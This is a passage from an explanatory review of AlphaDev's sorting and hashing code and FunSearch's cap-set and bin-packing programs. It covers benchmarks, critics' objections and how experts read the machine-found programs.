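Mankowitz and Michi announced that the new library code was up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. In an online discussion, a programmer with long experience of sorting code objected strongly to the way the announcement presented these figures, arguing that AlphaDev had saved one copy instruction and that the 70% came from replacing code full of jumps with a branchless network. People had known how to write such networks for years, but libc++ had not been using one.

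The review supports the critic on this point, since Dionne had explained the gains the same way. Kutenin put the typical improvement on integers at 2% to 3% and attributed most of it to removing jumps. Gelmi's benchmarks also showed gains on ARM processors, where removing the copy saves nothing. ARM's conditional instruction can write its result to a third register, so a comparator needs no temporary copy. Justine's ARM version of the three-item routine has 13 instructions, none of which makes a temporary copy.

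The difference between 70% and 1.7% probably comes from how `std::sort` handles long lists. It splits them into pieces of about 30 numbers or fewer, then sorts each piece with insertion sort, which moves one number at a time into its place among those already sorted. Insertion sort uses the three-item routine only for its first three numbers. Code that AlphaDev didn't write does the rest of the work on a long list.

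Ullrich and Hack used a search without a neural network to find all 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three items. They also timed each program, both alone and as the last step of a quicksort and a mergesort, two standard methods for sorting longer lists. The table gives some of their results in milliseconds.

| Three-item routine | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest from Ullrich and Hack's search | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
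| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Hand-written C++, compiled without jumps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| Hand-written C++, compiled with jumps | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
| Slowest from Ullrich and Hack's search | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

The two hand-written routines do the same comparisons and swaps, but one works directly on memory and the other works on local variables, which lets the compiler use conditional moves. Switching to local variables is enough to cut the time from 27.7 to 6.6 milliseconds, slightly less than AlphaDev's time. AlphaDev's routine is one instruction shorter because it omits a copy, but any effect of that is too small to see here.

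The fastest and slowest programs from the search have the same number of instructions, but the slowest takes nearly twice as long when run alone. Length is therefore a poor way to choose among the shortest programs. AlphaDev's routine ranked 1,494th of about 5,600 in that test. Ullrich and Hack's best program was about 4% faster than AlphaDev's in quicksort and 6% faster in mergesort. Some of that lead may be luck, since the fastest of several thousand measured programs probably had a favourable measurement.

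For longer kernels, the search produced more programs than Ullrich and Hack could time. They found over 2.2 million four-item programs of the minimum length and timed 4,000 of the most promising, one of which was about 3% faster than AlphaDev's in quicksort. For five items, their best program took 14.84 milliseconds, compared with 16.20 for AlphaDev's.

Changing the type of instruction helped more. Processors also have instructions that compute the minimum or maximum of two values, which AlphaDev did not use. An ordinary three-item sorting network written with these instructions took 5.29 milliseconds, faster than the best conditional-move program that Ullrich and Hack had found. Their search found a version that took 4.57 milliseconds. The results for four and five items followed the same pattern. In these tests, the researchers' choice of which instructions AlphaDev could use affected speed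 more than anything AlphaDev found within those limits.

Neri had already challenged the speed claim in July 2023 with a plain C++ function that compiles to 18 instructions. In his benchmarks, AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took 6% to 29% longer than his function, depending on the compiler and processor. He did not claim the function was original and thought somebody had very likely written it before. In Ullrich and Hack's benchmarks, Neri's code was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside both longer sorts. Results from benchmarks this small depend heavily on the surrounding code, so neither set shows which routine is better in general.

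Justine reported that a simple sorting function ran at 255 megabytes per second with the kernels and 275 without them. But that function switches to insertion sort at 32 items, so the kernels run only when a longer list splits off a piece of two to five items. The test therefore mostly measured the time spent checking for those rare cases. Justine also complained, fairly, that the paper and the announcement should have explained that the published fragment was only part of a sorting routine, although a translation error contributed to Justine's wrong result for 3, 1, 2.

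### Was it a new algorithm?

Mankowitz and colleagues describe AlphaDev's results as "hitherto unknown routines", and the announcement refers to new sorting algorithms. The critic in the online discussion replied that AlphaDev had found no new algorithm, because the three-item routine is just insertion sort with its loop written out. The critic is right about the method, which orders two items and then inserts the third, as in a textbook insertion sort. But AlphaDev's version does the last insertion on an x86 processor with one fewer copy. None of the critics mentioned here gives an earlier example of that exact saving, so the instruction sequence may well have been new even though the algorithm was not.

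The critic also disputed the announcement's claim that this was the first change to that part of the sorting library in over a decade. In 2014 the critic had reported that libc++'s sorting function took time proportional to the square of the list's length on some lists. Developers fixed this in late 2021 by making the function switch to a different method when it splits a list badly. The claim may be defensible if "this part" means only the short routines, but readers could easily conclude that experts had found nothing to improve in the whole function for ten years.

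Another participant replied that it hardly matters whether a person could have found the same improvement. A 2% faster sorting routine is a minor result, they argued, but a program that finds such improvements automatically could be applied to many other routines. The critic largely agreed, calling the research good and objecting only to how Google DeepMind had described it.

Ullrich and Hack tried several existing tools for automatic program construction. The best, a constraint solver, found a three-item kernel in under a second, but none found a four-item kernel, even with a week on a larger machine. STOKE, the search program by Schkufza and colleagues, failed even on three items. So AlphaDev had done something that these general tools could not. But Ullrich and Hack's own search then did it much faster, using rules they had designed specifically for sorting. AlphaDev's researchers had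 also supplied rules about which moves to allow, so both methods relied on human knowledge of the problem.

Another participant claimed to have been among the experts who reviewed AlphaDev's sorting and hashing work. This person called the results "incomprehensible for humans" and took them as evidence that the best programs look inhuman. That is hard to reconcile with the sorting code, since Kutenin explained the three-item routine within weeks of the merge and Justine later rewrote the library's version as short C functions. The comment may fit raw assembly better, particularly for longer programs. It does suggest that at least one reviewer was willing to approve code for its performance without finding it easy to understand.

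### The hash function

The same participant gave some details of AlphaDev's other contribution to a public library, a change to the hash function in Abseil, Google's open-source collection of C++ code. A *hash function* turns a key, such as a name, into a number, and a *hash table* uses that number to decide where to store the entry. Two keys *collide* when they get the same place, and many collisions slow the table down. A good hash function is quick to compute and spreads keys evenly.

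AlphaDev's change applies to keys of 9 to 16 bytes, and Mankowitz and Michi reported that it made hashing them 30% faster. According to the participant, AlphaDev replaced the old code's two multiplications with one multiplication and a *rotation*, which shifts a number's bits and moves any that fall off one end to the other. The new function spread keys well on real workloads and "almost passed" SMHasher, a public suite of tests for hash functions. The engineers decided this was good enough to try in production, and they kept it.

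Other programmers objected that AlphaDev had tuned the function to speed tests and a test suite. To see the concern, suppose a table has 100 places and stores each key by its last two digits. Random keys spread out evenly, so a test with random keys would reveal no problem, but every key ending in 05, such as 105 or 205, goes to the same place. A test suite can include that pattern, and a search system can learn to avoid it, but there may be other bad patterns that nobody has included.

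The objector wanted a *universal* hash function, which has a proven limit on the chance that two keys collide. One standard design picks two secret numbers, a and b, at random when the program starts. It multiplies each key by a, adds b, takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime, and then takes the remainder after dividing that result by the number of places. For any two different keys smaller than the prime, the chance of a collision is at most about one in the number of places, so nobody can prepare a set of colliding keys without knowing a and b. Without such a guarantee, an attacker might find keys that collide for most choices of the secret numbers and use them to overload a server.

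A defender of AlphaDev's approach replied that most hash tables must balance speed against collisions, and that only a benchmark can find the best balance for a real application. A slightly worse spread may be worth it if every lookup is faster. The objector answered that fast hash functions with proven guarantees already exist, so engineers don't have to choose between speed and proof.

Somebody else found a possible weakness by reading the code. The function rotates part of the key by 53 bits, which is six whole bytes plus five bits. Rotating by whole bytes only reorders the characters in that part of the key. The commenter reasoned that if 53 works much better than 5, the quality of the hash must depend on where the keys differ, which would suggest that AlphaDev had fitted the function to the keys in its tests. Nobody in the discussion reported comparing the two rotations.

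Reading the hash function raised a useful question that reading could not answer. Testing settled the matter for the three-item sort, but it can't here, because no set of test keys can show that a hash function will spread the keys of every future program well.

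## How does FunSearch work, and what did mathematicians learn from its cap-set programs?

FunSearch's developers tested it mainly on the cap set problem, the search for large sets of vectors with no three on a line. Researchers read its code for ideas and found one that led to a better result, whereas engineers read AlphaDev's code mostly to decide whether to trust it.

### A fixed program with one open function

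Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a skeleton for cap sets that lists all 3ⁿ vectors of length n and scores each one with a *priority function*, the only part FunSearch may change. The skeleton then takes the remaining vector with the highest score, rules out every vector that would complete a line with two it has already taken, and repeats until no vectors are left. The evaluator returns the size of the finished set.

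The search starts from a priority function that scores every vector 0, so the skeleton goes through the vectors in dictionary order. The two-dimensional case has only nine vectors, so a person can work through it by hand. Three different vectors lie on a line when their entries in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3.

- The skeleton takes (0,0), then (0,1). Together they rule out (0,2).
- It takes (1,0), which rules out (2,0), on a line with (0,0), and (2,2), on a line with (0,1).
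- It takes (1,1), which rules out (1,2) and (2,1).

That leaves nothing to add. The set has four vectors, the most possible in two dimensions.

In any dimension, the starting function gives the same set as the `build` program shown earlier, every vector of 0s and 1s. This invented priority function does better in three dimensions, where it reaches the maximum of 9:

```python
def priority(el, n):
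    x, y, z = el
    return 1 if z == (x*x + y*y) % 3 else 0
```

Nine vectors score 1, one for each choice of x and y. No three of them lie on a line. If three did, their entries in each coordinate would be all equal or all different, and so would sum to a multiple of 3. The squares of three equal entries also sum to a multiple of 3, but the squares of 0, 1 and 2 sum to 5, which is 2 modulo 3. At least one of x and y must vary, or the three vectors would be the same, so the z entries sum to 1 or 2 modulo 3 and the vectors can't lie on a line.

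FunSearch looks for formulas like this in higher dimensions, where nobody knows the answer. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and the starting function gives a set of 256 of them.

In his talk *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi (2026), a co-author of the paper, points out that the skeleton guarantees a valid cap set. It never adds a vector that completes a line, whatever the priority function is. People read the priority function to find out why the set is large, but they don't need to understand it to trust the set it produces.

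### Prompts, islands and short programs

The language model was Codey, a Google model for writing code. It was *frozen*, meaning the researchers did not train it further on their problems. Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, labelled `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` in order of increasing score, followed by the header of a third, `priority_v2`, which the model completes. FunSearch runs each new function for up to 30 seconds and discards any that crash, run out of time or produce invalid output.

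The database has ten separate populations, or *islands*. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and the new function goes back there. Every four hours FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island, which replaces stalled lines of development with more promising ones.

Within each island, FunSearch groups programs that earned the same scores on every test input. It picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that falls from 0.1 towards 0 and resets after every 30,000 programs. If s is the size of the set, a group whose set is one vector larger is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked, even at T = 0.1. FunSearch therefore draws almost entirely on each island's current best programs, which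 probably explains why separate islands matter so much.

Within the chosen group, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs. The formula printed in the paper would favour longer ones, because it divides by a negative number. This is presumably a misprint, since the text clearly describes a preference for shorter programs.

### The 512-vector set

FunSearch found a cap set with 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. In dimensions three to seven, it matched the existing records, which are known to be optimal up to dimension six.

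Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a two-million-program run on a related problem, using a smaller open model, would cost $800 to $1,400 in rented computing. If the cap-set runs cost about the same, all 140 would total $112,000 to $196,000.

The researchers began with the list of 512 vectors, in the order the skeleton had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros. There are 256 vectors without zeros, so they wanted to know which half this was, and they went back to the priority function for a hint. The relevant part, condensed, is:

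```python
if el.count(0) == 0:
    score += n ** 2
    for i in (1, 2, 3):
        if el[i] == el[-i]:
            score *= 1.5
```

In Python, `el[-1]` is the last entry and `el[-2]` is the one before it. The code raises the score when an entry near the start equals its counterpart near the end. The researchers called each match a *reflection* and found that the set contains exactly those vectors without zeros that have two or three reflections.

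Working through the whole function confirms this. It gives at least 255 points to each of the 128 zero-free vectors with two or more reflections and at most 216 to any other vector, so the skeleton takes those 128 first. No three of them can lie on a line, for the same reason as in a set made only of 0s and 1s. Scoring the other 128 zero-free vectors lower also helps. If the skeleton took all 256, they would rule out every remaining vector, and the set would be no larger than the one from the starting function.

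The code was less helpful for the rest of the set, which consists of 256 vectors with four nonzero entries and 128 with five, so the researchers had to study the vectors directly. Their simplified construction still relies on lists of 32 allowed patterns, with no explanation of why those patterns fit together. They noticed a strong resemblance to the Hill cap, a well-known set of 112 vectors in six dimensions.

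Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, used that resemblance to derive a 512-vector cap from the Hill cap. In the Hill cap, 16 vectors have zeros in both of the last two coordinates. The other 96 form 48 pairs, and the two vectors in a pair differ only by swapping 1s and 2s in those coordinates. Holden replaces the two coordinates with four new ones. Each of the 16 vectors and each of the 48 pairs then gives eight vectors that differ only in the new coordinates, for a total of 8 × 16 + 8 × 48 = 512.

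Holden proves that this step turns any cap set with the same kind of symmetry into a larger cap set. A computer check on all 6,561 vectors then showed that the result is FunSearch's set after a linear change of coordinates. The check used the simplified rule that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had worked out by hand. Their rule gave later mathematicians a compact description and a good clue, but a proof of why the construction works came almost three years later.

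### From cap sets to admissible sets

Mathematicians are usually more interested in how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension increases. If c(n) is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the *capacity* is the limit of c(n)^(1/n) as n increases, which is roughly the factor by which that size grows with each extra dimension.

Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another produces a cap set in the combined dimension, so a set of size s in n dimensions gives a growth rate of at least s^(1/n). The new 512-vector set gives a bound of 2.181, weaker than the 2.196 from the Hill cap. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that no single cap set can give the best possible growth rate in this way.

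Better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets. An admissible set is a collection of vectors of length n whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. In the version FunSearch used, every vector has exactly w nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in exactly the same positions. Any three different vectors must also have a position where their entries are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 2), in any order.

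For n = 3 and w = 2, the vectors (0,1,2), (2,0,1) and (1,2,0) meet the requirement, since their first entries are 0, 2 and 1. The vectors (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) don't, because every position has one 0 and two 1s. The first set is *full-size* because it uses all three ways to choose two positions out of three.

Building a cap set from these instructions requires three sets of vectors of length six, P₀ with 12 vectors and P₁ and P₂ with 112 each. Each set is a cap set by itself. Two vectors from P₀ and one from P₁ or P₂ never sum to zero, and neither do three vectors with one from each set. Holden describes suitable sets, which come from a cap set published in 1994.

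The instruction (0,1,2) now means "join a vector from P₀, one from P₁ and one from P₂". It produces 12 × 112 × 112 = 150,528 vectors of length 18. The three instructions together produce 451,584.

The result has no lines. If three vectors come from three different instructions, the admissibility rule guarantees a position where their parts cannot sum to zero. If two come from the same instruction and the third from another, the first two have a 0 in some position where the third doesn't, so they cannot sum to zero either. Three different vectors from one instruction cannot lie on a line because P₀, P₁ and P₂ are cap sets.

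The record bounds use longer versions of this recipe. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, used an admissible set with n = 11 and w = 7 to construct a cap set in 56,232 dimensions, which gave a growth rate of 2.2180.

### The symmetry in the code

FunSearch first found a full-size admissible set for n = 12 and w = 7. It has 792 vectors and raises the bound slightly, to 2.2184. The researchers read the priority function to learn what it was doing, and also used FunSearch to make it easier to read.

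They did this by changing the score. The skeleton skips a high-priority vector if adding it would break the admissibility rule. When a function relies on many such skips, it is hard to tell from the function which vectors end up in the set. So the researchers subtracted a millionth of a point for each skipped vector that had a higher priority than some vector in the set. There are only 531,441 vectors, so the penalty was always less than one point, and losing a vector to reduce it never improved the score. The new function was longer than the old one, but its regularities were easier to see.

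The function loops over positions 0 to 11 and adjusts the score according to the entries. For instance, it subtracts 6.3 if entry i is 2, entry i − 4 is 0 and entry i − 8 is 2. Negative positions count from the end, so for i = 1 these are entries 1, 9 and 5. Every condition likewise checks entries from only one of four groups: {0,4,8}, {1,5,9}, {2,6,10} or {3,7,11}. The position itself affects the score only through its remainder when divided by 4, which is the same throughout a group.

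Rotating the three entries within a group therefore leaves a vector's priority unchanged. The skeleton could still have kept one vector and skipped its rotated version, but the researchers checked the admissible set and found that it had the same symmetry. The small example above is also symmetric, since rotating (0,1,2) gives the other two vectors.

The researchers then guessed that larger symmetric sets existed, and rewrote the skeleton to build only those. When rotations are treated as the same, each group of three entries needs only seven possibilities. For n = 24, this reduces the candidates from about 282 billion vectors to about 5.8 million (7⁸) shorter codes. The researchers also proved that any collection of these codes that passes certain checks expands into a valid admissible set. FunSearch then found two larger sets that improved the bound further.

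| Admissible set | Size | Growth rate | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 11, w = 7 | full | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| n = 12, w = 7 | full | 2.2184 | FunSearch |
| n = 15, w = 10 | full | 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| n = 24, w = 17 | 237,984 of 346,104 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

About four fifths of the improvement over Tyrrell's bound came after people had read the code. Without the symmetry, FunSearch didn't find the full-size set for n = 15.

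People did much of the work. They chose admissible sets as the target, designed the score that made the function clearer, noticed the groups, tested the set, proved the theorem about the codes and rewrote the skeleton. But the regularity was in the program before anyone looked for it, and it wasn't an accident of one run. Three of five runs found a full-size set for n = 12, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are.

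Someone with only the list of 792 vectors might also have discovered this by using software to look for permutations that leave the list unchanged. But they would have had to think of doing so, whereas people reading the code could see the pattern while just trying to understand the program.

The researchers did not have to understand the whole function. They didn't explain why it subtracts 6.3 in one case and 2.2 in another, and they could not have predicted from the code alone that it would produce a full-size set. But they understood enough to improve the next search, a kind of benefit that Fawzi calls "actionable" interpretability in his talk. This is a weaker requirement than being able to predict and explain a program's results.

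The supplement compares FunSearch with a conventional constraint solver, but the comparison doesn't show how much FunSearch was still needed once the symmetry was known. The researchers ran the solver on the same problems, as 1,024 parallel jobs of at least 50 hours each. Even with constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand, it got no further than n = 11. But they report no test in which the solver also had the new symmetry, and it might have done much better in the smaller search space.

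### Davis's criticism

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the FunSearch paper in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) and argued that the excitement about it was unwarranted. He considered the results moderately interesting but said he was not qualified to judge their mathematical importance. He mainly objected to the publicity and to what people were inferring from the use of a language model.

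Google DeepMind (2023) announced that FunSearch had made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems using language models. The FunSearch paper quotes Terence Tao, who once called the cap set problem "perhaps my favourite open question". Davis pointed out that Tao's main question was whether cap sets can keep a fixed share of all vectors as the dimension grows. Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, and Dion Gijswijt had already proved in 2017 that they cannot.

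Davis argued that the model shows very little mathematical understanding. FunSearch gives it two functions and has it write a third, millions of times, without telling it what problem they are meant to solve, so even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability, he argued.

This is slightly overstated. According to the paper, the prompt leaves out the skeleton's other functions but keeps the rest of the file's structure, which in the printed example starts with the line "Finds large cap sets." Still, Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis about what the model does. They believe it makes little use of context and mainly supplies varied, valid programs with an occasional good idea, and Romera-Paredes called it a "creativity engine" in Scientific American.

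The experiments suggest that the model makes the search much faster. On the n = 15 problem, where a full-size set has 3,003 vectors, the researchers replaced the model with hand-designed random edits. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come closer than 240 vectors to the full set. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run from Pawan Kumar, one of the paper's authors. That run was 468 vectors short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls, and complete after about 1.7 million.

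Other parts of the system mattered too. FunSearch found the full set in two of five runs with two earlier programs in each prompt, and in one of five with a single program, but five runs are too few to show that two programs are better. It never found the set in five runs without the skeleton, five without evolution or five with only one island. With StarCoder, a smaller open model, FunSearch never found the full set but still beat the earlier bound on the growth rate.

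Davis was surprised that the team had used such a simple greedy skeleton and suggested trying more sophisticated searches. The supplement partly addresses this. The researchers had tried priority functions that took account of the vectors already chosen, and these did no better. Davis also asked whether the team had tried reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaDev. Alhussein Fawzi, a co-author, replied by email that they had first tried using it to build the sets directly, but it did not scale to large problems. They had not tried it on functions.

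Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch works well partly because it searches for objects with short descriptions. Davis objected that a short description isn't enough, because a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, but would take far too long to run. He is right that the shortest program isn't the goal, but FunSearch's time limit would reject a program like that, so it favours programs that are both short and fast.

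Davis found the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project. He gave Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it, although the paper says only "we". He also acknowledged that the discovery depended on readable code. He doubted that it would happen again, because AI had produced several isolated successes in mathematics that led to nothing further. The paper does not say which other problems the team tried, so readers cannot tell how often FunSearch failed.

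### Later use and the bounds in late 2026

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Davis partly answered his own doubts by reporting that Ellenberg and colleagues had applied FunSearch to two more classes of problems in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025). Ellenberg told Davis that building a version mathematicians could use in practice had taken serious work, mostly by Kit Fraser-Taliente. The code DeepMind released with the original paper ran on a single thread and came without a language model or the distributed system needed for large runs.

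Davis concluded from this, and from the many problems AlphaEvolve had addressed, that the approach could sometimes be useful. That answers his question about whether FunSearch would work on other problems, but not his question about whether reading the code would lead to another discovery like the symmetry.

FunSearch's cap set is still the largest known in eight dimensions, but Holden has since improved the records in dimensions nine and eleven. The upper bounds in this table come from computer searches cited in *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026).

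| Dimension | Record before FunSearch | FunSearch | Record in November 2026 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 236 | 236 | 236 | 291 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 | 512 | 771 |
| 9 | 1,082 | 1,082 | 1,104 | 2,070 |
| 10 | 2,432 | – | 2,432 | 5,619 |
| 11 | 5,504 | – | 5,744 | – |

The new nine-dimensional set contains two copies of FunSearch's 512-vector set, up to a change of coordinates, plus 80 other vectors. Holden built the new set from an older 236-vector set, using the same copying step that explains the 512-vector set. He used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to help with the computer exploration and the manuscript.

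Later work has also raised the lower bound on the growth rate. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) reports that Zhai and colleagues raised FunSearch's 2.2202 to 2.2203 with longer admissible vectors, and that Eric Naslund then announced 2.22175. Lu proves that the rate is above 2.2292, which improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's.

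Lu's construction starts from a family of 352 sets that Paul Erdős and others built by hand, and it doesn't use FunSearch's admissible sets. It allows some of the small building blocks to contain lines, which the admissible-set method forbids. The best upper bound is still Ellenberg and Gijswijt's 2.7551. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between that and Tyrrell's lower bound, and Lu's result brings the total to about 2%.

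## Can experts understand FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics?

Mathematicians could use FunSearch's cap sets without understanding its priority functions, because the skeleton allowed only valid sets. With bin packing, a user would install the program itself and run it on items nobody has seen yet. FunSearch's bin-packing programs are *heuristics*, practical rules that usually give good answers but don't guarantee the best one.

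### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the *online* version, items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one permanently before seeing the next.

The two usual heuristics, First Fit and Best Fit, open a new bin only when no open bin has room for the item. Otherwise, *First Fit* puts the item in the oldest bin with enough room, and *Best Fit* puts it in the fullest such bin. Suppose the older of two bins has 60 units left and the newer has 45. When an item of size 40 arrives, First Fit puts it in the older bin, leaving 20 units, and Best Fit puts it in the newer one, leaving 5.

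Best Fit can waste space even in very simple cases. Özcan and Parkes (2011), in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, give an example with bins that hold 6 units and items of size 2 or 3. If 2s and 3s alternate, Best Fit puts each 3 in a bin with a 2, leaving one unit that no item can fill, so twelve items take six bins. A rule that never mixes the sizes needs only five, two for the 2s and three for the 3s. On long random sequences, Best Fit fills bins to 92% on average, while the no-mixing rule fills them almost completely, though it sometimes has to open a new bin when an old one still has room for the item.

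### What FunSearch achieved

FunSearch's program receives the size of the new item and the space left in every bin that can hold it, including empty bins. It scores each bin, and the item goes into the highest-scoring one. FunSearch starts its search for programs from Best Fit.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved heuristics for two kinds of problems. In the *uniform* problems, item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin holds 150. In the *Weibull* problems, item sizes follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with an average of about 40, and each bin holds 100. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound. No method could use fewer bins than this bound, even with all the items known in advance.

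| Items | Sequence length | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch trained only on uniform sequences of 120 items and Weibull sequences of 5,000, but its heuristics also worked on longer sequences of the same kind. The result is easy to repeat. All ten FunSearch runs on Weibull items beat both standard heuristics. Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (*Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, 2025) wrote their own version of FunSearch with a different language model, and it beat Best Fit at all four uniform lengths.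 *X-evolve* (2025) reports results comparable to FunSearch's on the uniform problems after only about 100 calls to a model.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also read the code. They noticed that several of the heuristics use the fullest available bin only when the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually choose a bin that will have more room left. They explain that this avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Their example is a short program, condensed here:

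```python
score = 1000 - bins * (bins - item)
index = np.argmin(bins)                     # the fullest bin
score[index] *= item
score[index] -= (bins[index] - item) ** 4   # penalty for a loose fit
```

For an item of size 40, the program always chooses the fullest bin if the item would leave 11 units or fewer. With larger gaps, the fourth power soon makes the penalty enormous, but the penalty applies only to the fullest bin. If two open bins have 55 and 56 units left, the program rejects the first because it would leave a gap of 15, and puts the item in the second, leaving a gap of 16. No item is small enough to fit in either gap. The researchers' description summarizes the strategy fairly, but a reader couldn't predict this mistake from it.

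### A list of thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez, who work on scheduling and related problems, examined the best heuristics more closely. They call the best one for uniform items c12. It looks only at the gap that the item would leave in each bin:

| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

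An empty bin always scores 0.99, because an item of at most 100 leaves a gap of at least 50 in it. An empty bin is always available, so the program never picks a bin that scores less. It therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21. If no bin would leave a gap of 7 or less, it takes the oldest bin that would leave at least 22 units, and opens a new one if there isn't any.

An empty bin outscores a gap of 10 whether the gap scores 0.95 or 0.98. Removing five of the program's ten threshold tests would not change any decision. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already removed unused lines before printing their programs, but these five tests do run.

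The avoided range makes sense because the smallest item is 20. A gap of 8 to 19 can never be filled, and a gap of 20 or 21 can take only one or two of the 81 possible item sizes. Suppose items of 75, 60, 75 and 90 arrive. Best Fit puts the 60 on top of the first 75, which wastes 15 units, and ends up using three bins. c12 starts a second bin for the 60. The next 75 then fills the first bin exactly and the 90 fills the second, so c12 uses only two bins.

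If the sequence had stopped after the 60, though, c12 would have used two bins and Best Fit only one. Leaving bins open helps only if suitable items arrive later. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 does worse than Best Fit on average with fewer than about 90 items but uses about 2% fewer bins with 500. Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016), in *CHAMP*, had described the same problem in earlier machine-made packing rules and called it a "horizon effect". FunSearch's training sequences of 120 items were only just long enough for this strategy to beat Best Fit.

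To check their reading of c12, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simplified version that uses Best Fit for tight gaps and First Fit for gaps above 21. On 1,000 sequences of 500 items, it used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one bin. They could explain what c12 does and why it works, so c12 is interpretable in the sense used here.

### A score that depends on the neighbouring bin

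The best heuristic for Weibull items, which Herrmann and Pallez call c14, is shorter than c12 but much harder to understand. With the variables renamed and the first formula slightly simplified, it is:

```python
f = (space - space.max())**2 / item + space**2 * (item + 1) / item**3
f = np.where(space > item, -f, f)
f[1:] = f[1:] - f[:-1]
```

The first line gives fuller bins higher numbers, with rare exceptions. The second makes the number negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. If the program ended there, it would choose an exact fit whenever one existed and otherwise almost always open a new bin.

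The third line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez say that at this line they could no longer work out the program's behaviour from the code alone. The table illustrates the difficulty with an item of size 40 that arrives when two open bins have 50 and 70 units left. It gives the final scores for both orders of the bins.

| Order of the open bins | First bin | Second bin | New bin | Decision |
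|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, then 70 | −64.1 | 38.5 | 19.2 | Use the bin with 70 left |
| 70, then 50 | −25.6 | −38.5 | 57.7 | Open a new bin |

The item and the available space are the same in both cases, but the heuristic chooses the new bin in the second case because the bin before it in the list is fairly full. There is no obvious reason why the order of the bins should matter for packing.

The one clue Herrmann and Pallez found in the code was that a bin scores well if it is roomy and the bin before it is full. This led them to compare c14 with *Worst Fit*, which puts each item in the emptiest open bin, by running both rules on 50,000 items and checking their choices item by item. When both used an open bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit did not. The researchers found that in those cases Worst Fit would usually have left less than about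 20 units of space in the bin.

They summarize c14 as using an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest open bin that would still have more than about 20 units free, and otherwise a new bin. Only about 8% of the Weibull items are smaller than 20, so this is c12's strategy with different thresholds. But the number 20 appears nowhere in c14's code, and the summary is only approximate. In the second row of the table, following the summary would put the item in the bin with 70 left, but c14 opens a new one.

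Finding this out took expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and the paper describes only the successful ones. c14 clearly fails Herrmann and Pallez's test for interpretability, because nobody could have predicted from the code that it would beat Best Fit. It also fails an easier test, because readers can't predict where it will put the next item without doing all the arithmetic.

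### Finding the same rule in other programs

Herrmann and Pallez also examined a heuristic from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later system by Fei Liu and colleagues that evolves a description in words alongside the code. The system evolved this heuristic, also called EoH, using the same five Weibull training sequences as c14. The heuristic is less opaque because it scores each bin separately, but its formula mixes exponentials, square roots and a special case for small items. Herrmann and Pallez concluded that it was still largely hard to explain.

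Some algebra gets further than that. Apart from very tight fits and the special case, EoH's score depends on

item × √gap ÷ (item + gap).

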